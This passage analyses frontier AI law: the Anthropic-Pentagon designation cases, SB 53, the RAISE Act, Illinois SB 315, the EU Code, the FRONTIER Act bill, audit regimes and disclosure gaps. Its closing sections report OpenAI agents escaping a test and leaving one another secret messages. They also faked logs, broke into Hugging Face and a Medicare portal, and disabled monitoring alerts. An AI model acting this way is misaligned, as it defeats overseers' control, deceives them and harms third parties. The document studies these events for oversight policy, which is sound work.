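Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic and did not empower Hegseth to make contractors cut all ties with the company. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition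 Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

One judge dissented, reading the second statute as requiring malicious intent too (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels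 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about the Pentagon's own purchases. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The court did accept that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. But the argument is a much weaker justification for cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business.

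The D.C. Circuit's reasoning affects how developers train models, although neither side was arguing about a duty to file or consult. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less, although no contract term mentions training. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could use the same power against other American vendors whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The ruling could also make developers less candid in their filings, since a safety document that records a model's refusals might give the same government grounds to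 exclude it.

### Legal limits on conditions

A contract condition needs some link to the purchase. Presidents usually base orders about contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which is meant to give the government an economical and efficient way to buy goods and services. In September 2021 Biden relied on it to require federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts (the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits) ruled against the mandate in 2022 and early 2023, broadly because a law about government purchasing did not authorise such a sweeping health measure. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023 but withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the requirement, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

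By that standard, a duty to document the model an agency is buying looks safe, because the agency needs to know what it is getting. A duty to give notice of the model's successor also has a plausible link to the purchase. The California court found that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, so an agency that relies on Claude depends on Anthropic's future training runs. The link is weakest for runs that produce models the government will never buy, and an NIH-style condition would cover those runs too. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the duty into a statute, because the vaccine cases concerned how much power the 1949 Act gives the president.

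Even Congress must respect the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that the government may decide what its own programme pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

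A government contract with an AI developer could probably require test results for the model the government is buying. A requirement that the developer publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would be much harder to defend. A duty to report on every training run falls between the two, because it covers facts rather than opinions but extends beyond the product being bought.

The sanction also matters. The California court explained that the government gets more deference when it acts as a contracting party, for instance by ending a contract, than when it uses its sovereign power. The court treated the measures against Anthropic as a use of sovereign power. The government would be in a stronger legal position if the only penalty for a missing filing were the loss of the contract.

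### How much leverage a contract gives

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would not quite pay for the chips in the example company's 45-day pre-training run. The table compares this amount with larger sums.

| Comparison | Annual amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin | $500 million | 20% |
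| Research spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger | $1 billion | 10% |
| Revenue test for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, averaged over three years | About $1.7 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic's forecast loss in 2026 from full exclusion ("multiple billions") | At least $2 billion | 5% or less |

The last row comes from Anthropic's evidence to the California court. A company can't lose more revenue than it has, so the agreement was worth less than 5% of Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue, and probably far less. A developer of that size could give up such a contract without much trouble.

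Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its other customers. The company feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients with Pentagon ties. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's leverage thus depends heavily on whether it can make its contractors enforce a condition. After the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts and subcontracts, but Hegseth's ban on all other business with the company remains blocked.

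Even the threat of losing billions did not persuade Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. A filing duty would be much easier to accept, because it costs little and leaves decisions to the company. Most developers with federal customers would probably comply, unless they thought the filing would expose trade secrets. But a developer that does not sell to the government would be exempt, like a private DNA laboratory, even though it might be training an equally dangerous model.

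The government may also need the developer. The Pentagon was still exchanging draft terms with Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close". Breaking Defense reported in June that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, and that the new memorandum's waivers allowed for this. An agency that depends on a particular model would find it hard to cancel the contract over a missing filing.

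## What developers must document and file

Frontier AI laws require much the same documents from developers wherever they apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the third to use the same core template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would create similar federal duties. In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter sets out how to meet the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk.

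Suppose all these rules, including the bill as introduced, apply to the example company in 2028. By then it is an established developer, large enough to fall under every tier. It reviews its safety framework in January and releases a model in March. In July a thief copies that model's weights. On 3 August the company starts a 45-day pre-training run for its next model, and in December an auditor reports on the year. The table shows what each document would reveal about the August run.

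| Document | Who receives it | When it covers the August run |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act only) | New York's Department of Financial Services or the federal Commerce Department | On file before training, but does not describe the run |
| Safety framework | The public | Exists before training, as general rules for all the company's models |
| Summary of internal-deployment risk | A state or federal office, in confidence | During training, if the company uses the new model or uses older ones to build it |
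| Incident report | A state or federal office, in confidence | During training, if something goes badly wrong |
| Audit report | Officials, and the public in redacted form | Usually after the run |
| Report on a new model | The public | At release |

The laws differ more in their deadlines, recipients and penalties. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, developers must send summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and incident reports to both that agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, according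 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office | Under secretary of commerce |
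| Internal-deployment summary | Every three months | Periodic | Regular | Part of the model report | Every three months |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
| Outside compliance audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None; yearly self-assessment | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Separate limit for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million | $1 million per violation per day |

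### The safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. The framework must explain how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including a model getting around the company's oversight. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

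The company must explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but none of the ten topics covers the decision to start or continue training. A company could still promise in its framework to pause a training run if tests crossed a threshold. Breaking that promise would violate the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

The company may also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could relax a threshold on 10 August and wait until 9 September to explain why, when more than four-fifths of pre-training would be complete. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 30-day rule but would give officials more influence over the contents of frameworks, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation.

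Under the European Code, a signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. The first-time developer in the earlier example, which notified the Commission on 15 August, would have to finish its framework by 12 September, a few days before pre-training ended.

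New York's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both make work on a model conditional on a filing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. The company could lift this hold by filing. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, so an official would have little to object to. It doesn't cover planned training runs. The penalty for not having a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is small for a large frontier developer, which by definition has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

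### The report on a new model

The company must publish a report on its model "before, or concurrently with" the release in March. In California, every frontier developer's report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that developers already publish with their models can serve as the report if they contain this information.

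A report that appears on release day gives nobody outside the company time to respond. Internal use and access for outside testers do not count as deployment, so they do not require a report. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publication if it first supplied the model in secret for security reasons, for instance to a defence agency. The under secretary would receive the report at once, and the public would see it when the company deployed the model openly.

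The bill requires every developer above the compute threshold to file this report and the incident reports, regardless of revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes this as a fix for an earlier draft, under which a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties. In California, smaller developers have the same two duties, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

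Under the European Code, developers send the AI Office a model report by the time the model reaches the market, or a little later if they first send an interim version. They publish a summary at most. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office can learn from a report filed at release how the developer used the model internally in the preceding months, but too late to affect that use.

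### Summaries of internal deployment

The quarterly summaries come closest to oversight of training. California requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to agree to the change.

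Neither text lists what a summary must contain, so the company does not have to name the models it assessed or provide test scores. Because of the word "any", a company that made no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to send, unless its own framework promised one.

It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes training. Both texts list development, storage, use and deployment separately when they define catastrophic risk, which suggests that developing a model is different from using it. On that reading, the company's September summary could leave out the model that was in pre-training during August and half of September. The summary would have to cover that model once staff began to use it, and would also cover the older model released in March if, for example, engineers were using it to write training code for its successor.

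Such use is now common. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. A model with this kind of access could insert vulnerabilities into code, distort safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor.

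Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what developers should disclose about these deployments, and they drew up their own list. It covers models that a company uses for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. The developer would report on four subjects:

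- capabilities, including scores on public tests of AI research and software engineering, any large gap between internal and public models, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models
- usage, including the tasks the models perform, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- safety mitigations, including how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors
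- governance, including who has access, which uses the company prohibits and how it responds to worrying behaviour

A regulator would learn the most about a training run from the answers to the usage questions. If the company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of pipeline changes in the spring but only 40% in the summer, the regulator would see that human oversight had shrunk just as training began, and could ask why. SB 53 does not currently require the company to report either figure.

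Developers have reasons to object to disclosure, because rivals could learn of a new pre-training run from a sudden shift in computing power well before release, and might speed up their own work in response. A detailed account of safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers keep public statements general and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted third parties. They would ask for test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, though they acknowledge that the most capable models may soon score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

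California already keeps the summaries confidential by exempting them from its public records law and restricting access to officials with a specific need to know. The under secretary would have to restrict access in the same way. The need for secrecy is therefore a weak reason to send a regulator less detail, if the agency can keep its files safe.

Even a short summary lets a regulator compare the company's conclusions with its published framework, the previous quarter's summary and, later, the model report. The summary also commits the company to a written account. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The FRONTIER Act bans knowing misstatements in the report on a new model. It also penalises false information in the registration statement and material misrepresentations in the reports that the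 largest developers must file after an outside assessment. None of these provisions covers the quarterly summaries, although the general federal law against lying to government agencies would.

But the Californian office can't verify much. SB 53 gives it no power to demand the assessment behind a summary or to examine the model. The law requires it to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, whereas the under secretary would have to review each summary. If a company states in a summary that tests found no serious risk, officials cannot tell whether the tests were hard enough or whether the company left out its most capable model.

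Direct access to a developer's systems can expose problems that even an accurate summary could miss. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities.

An employee who helped write the assessment could reveal that the summary misrepresented it. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The employee would still take a considerable personal risk.

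### Incident reports

In California, the company in the example does not have to report the July theft, because nobody is hurt. The theft of model weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident there only if it results in death or bodily injury. Davis Wright Tremaine found that Illinois closely follows California's definitions. If Illinois also follows this one, its shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

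The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened, even if no one had been injured. The European Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights. Reports under these rules are more useful to a regulator than one that arrives only after someone has used the stolen model to cause harm.

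Incidents during testing are harder to define. In July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it but does not exclude loss of control in such tests, so its reporting duty would probably cover a similar breach.

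An incident report in California needs little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymised totals. It may contain very little, because the law covers few companies and defines incidents narrowly.

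### Redactions and trade secrets

Confidential filings can contain trade secrets because the public never sees them. For published documents, California lets a developer remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

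Suppose the company's March report covers a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The company removes the questions that defeated the model's safeguards, because publishing them could be dangerous, and cites public safety. It might also remove an embarrassing result and cite the same reason. SB 53 does not require the company to send the unredacted report to the Office of Emergency Services and gives the office no procedure for challenging the cuts. To challenge them, the attorney general would have to suspect a violation and bring a case.

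Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, the under secretary would receive an unredacted copy of any such report and could see whether the company had hidden a dangerous recipe or a bad result. But the bill gives developers an extra ground for redaction, the protection of their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework consists largely of such mechanisms, so a company could withhold almost any part of it from the public.

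The bill is inconsistent about audit reports. It gives the under secretary and the attorney general only a redacted copy of the yearly compliance audit, yet its general rule on redactions would entitle the under secretary to the full text. The rules for the separate adequacy assessments are clearer. Both officials can obtain the full report and supporting material on request. If they or a participating state attorney general think the public version withholds too much, the under secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. The bill exempts the adequacy assessments from federal freedom-of-information requests, but not the quarterly summaries.

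The European Code distinguishes more clearly between disclosure to the regulator and disclosure to the public. Developers give the AI Office unredacted documents, unless national security law requires redactions, and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Auditing compliance and auditing adequacy

Earlier laws rely on documents that developers write themselves, but Illinois will require independent verification (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Illinois audit examines the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of every large frontier developer.

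In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised in its framework. Under the bill, the auditor would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, though the company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no copies. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

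This kind of audit would expose a company that had promised to test a model before using it internally and then skipped the tests. But a company whose framework required one test a year would pass by running that test, even if its models became dangerous within months. A company with strict rules also has more ways to fail than one with vague rules, so companies have an incentive to keep their rules vague unless someone reviews the rules themselves.

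Section 5 of the bill would require each very large frontier developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the under secretary. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, there are about five such developers. The verifier would judge whether the framework, its governance and the company's mitigations were good enough for both internal use and release. It would report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

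The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The under secretary would have the company's response to the assessment, including that opinion, by day 30. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. Without such an order, section 5 itself requires the company to answer the recommendations but not to follow them. However, the under secretary would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

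The standard for adequacy could be weak. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers must judge whether mitigation is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that causes $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion. A company with several billion dollars in revenue could plausibly claim that its model was worth more than that to customers. The model would pass on this calculation, and the more useful it was, the more risk the company could take. Regulations could set stricter methods, since the under secretary would have to approve each verifier's plan for measuring risk.

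Verifiers would also face conflicting pressures. Fathom, which promotes this model, expects competition between them to keep their methods up to date. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and with about five potential clients, a verifier that lost one by being strict would lose about a fifth of the market. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury.

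The European Code requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. However, they do this assessment themselves and send it to the AI Office.

Even a six-monthly adequacy report could miss the August run, since the company could complete all 45 days of pre-training between two reports. The verifier would have continuing access and could ask about the run, but nothing in the bill requires the company to announce it. A revised FRONTIER Act might narrow this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, wants to expand incident reporting. She would also require disclosure and audits of developers' recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Trahan published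 a summary of the changes on 19 November, but a week later no bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. The text will have to specify whether a developer must disclose such work before a training run or only afterwards.

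## Whether filing duties change what developers do

The example company could file every document these laws require and still carry out its August run as planned. A filing changes the run only if writing it, or knowing who may read it, gives someone at the company a reason to act differently.

Sometimes preparing a filing is enough to change what a developer does. Suppose an engineer who has to summarise the risks of using the company's current model in-house asks how much of the training code written by that model has been checked by a person, and nobody knows. The company counts, finds that the share is low and adds a review. This happens only if the company can easily reduce the risk and had overlooked it, since a company that has already measured and accepted a risk learns nothing by writing it down.

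A filing can also make a manager answerable. If the head of research approves a summary that mentions the unchecked code, and the model later damages another firm's systems, he can't claim that nobody warned him. He therefore has a reason to deal with the problem, but also to keep it out of the summary. A ban on false statements makes leaving it out riskier, whereas a company with no filing duty could have stayed silent.

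When these documents are published, researchers can also compare developers' frameworks, customers can ask why a rival tests more often, and a prosecutor can compare the company's conduct with its promises.

California's legislators weakened several of these pressures when they amended SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents, so outsiders cannot compare them. They dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, although a contractor may be the one who notices a false summary. They added the good-faith exemption for false statements, which is fair to honest authors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

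### Pollution plans and hiring audits

The best evidence that planning duties can work comes from pollution control. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied American state laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Each plant had to review its production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not prescribe a technology or a level of pollution, and a manager could have written the plan without carrying it out.

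Bennear compared plants covered by these laws with plants that were not, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report the toxic chemicals they release. The total weight of chemicals released fell further at the plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste (source reduction), which suggests that at least some managers used their plans.

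*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* supports the same conclusion. It used differences in the timing and content of states' pollution-prevention programmes to estimate their effect on individual plants. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

These results have limits. States chose whether to pass planning laws, and those that did may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways. Total weight is a crude measure of harm, since a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* cautions that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports, so part of a reported fall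 might reflect a change in reporting rather than in actual releases.

The effect on AI developers would probably be weaker. A planning exercise can show a plant how to save enough on solvent to cover the cost of the changes. A developer that delays a training run to improve its oversight, by contrast, loses time to its rivals. Some precautions would still pay for themselves, because a developer whose agents attack another company may lose customers and face lawsuits. But if a precaution mainly protects strangers, a plan alone gives the developer little reason to take it.

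New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a less encouraging precedent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law prohibits employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify employees or job candidates. The city largely left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

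Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to figures cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That is a tiny number for a city with so many employers, but it does not measure how many broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company without a published audit is ignoring its duty, has judged that its software falls outside the definition, or does not use such software at all.

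A compute threshold gives an AI developer less room to interpret a law as not covering it. Incident reporting is more like the New York law, because the developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident. If it decides that the event does not, the regulator may never hear of it.

### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether developers comply with SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

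She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached its risk thresholds for an incident report. If the state received no reports in the following months, the companies may have obeyed the law, or they may have missed incidents or interpreted the definition narrowly. California's yearly incident totals will not show which explanation is correct if they are close to zero.

Outsiders can check whether a published safety framework addresses each of the law's ten topics, but not whether the company keeps its promises.

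Before the law, voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, found that the industry had not settled on common norms for transparency. Too little was public about where companies got their data, how they kept models safe and secure, how they tested them before release and what effects the models had afterward. The report recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know and others check it independently.

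In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a version of this policy and as a way to generate evidence for later laws. They also write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, a point the events of summer 2026 support.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal test and reached the internet. They left one another secret messages, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The California Attorney General sued over the incident, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records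 OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was eight days after the attack ended and one day after the company traced it to its own agents. If SB 53 had applied and its 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI's announcement came before both deadlines, though neither text required it.

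Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's emergency office told the August hearing the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His article describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. This suggests the break-in was not reportable because it happened during a test, but SB 53's wording is more complicated.

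The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them, including loss of control, count only if harm results. The break-in hurt nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only kind for which the law excludes tests, and it excludes only evaluations designed to produce such deception.

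The faked logs look like deception of this kind. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, not trying to make them deceive it, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. The state could still have concluded that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. On this reading, the main obstacles to reporting were the requirement of harm and the high threshold for risk, and deleting the words about evaluations would not alone have made the break-in clearly reportable.

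California's legislators had considered a broader law. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is defending his own bill, and a report would have come after the attack. The yearly outside audits in SB 1047 might have helped more if an auditor had noticed before the attack that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough.

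No other American frontier law was in force to fill the gap. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It is less clear whether European rules applied. The Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the underlying duties concern models on the EU market. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public might not know if OpenAI had filed one.

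A reporting deadline also has little effect on a company that does not monitor for incidents. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If the deadline runs from discovery, poor monitoring postpones it. A law that requires reports therefore also needs to require monitoring, because developers that monitor less will find fewer incidents to report.

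OpenAI now agrees with part of this. In August it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal concerns conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. That test would fit the Hugging Face case much better than one based on deaths and injuries.

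### What the law brought out

Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. The company published its own technical report and gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report described how about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. This account was much more detailed than the few basic facts that SB 53 requires in an incident report.

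But OpenAI also set the limits of that account. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. A regulator would most want answers to those questions, and an investigator with legal powers would not need to accept such terms.

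Other incidents became public in other ways. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI disclosed, after reviewing its models' behaviour, that agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two federal agencies. The figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI's answers to the state attorney general.

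| Information | How it came out | Who decided what to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | OpenAI |
| How the agents worked together | The METR and Redwood investigation | The investigators, within limits agreed with OpenAI |
| The hijacked German website | News reporting | Reuters |
| Contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | OpenAI's review of its models' activity | OpenAI |
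| More than 80 losses of control during testing | The state's investigation | OpenAI, answering the attorney general |

Only the case in the last row involved legal pressure, which came from the attorney general's general powers of investigation, not from a filing duty. NPR reported that the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the figure suggests that voluntary disclosure left out much of the problem.

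Bonta may have learned of the incident early through another channel. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico story, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement does not cover other developers.

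A later disclosure may come closer to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If an agent did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to find a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

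### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's models had already obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The BBC and the *New York Times* covered the case on 23 September.

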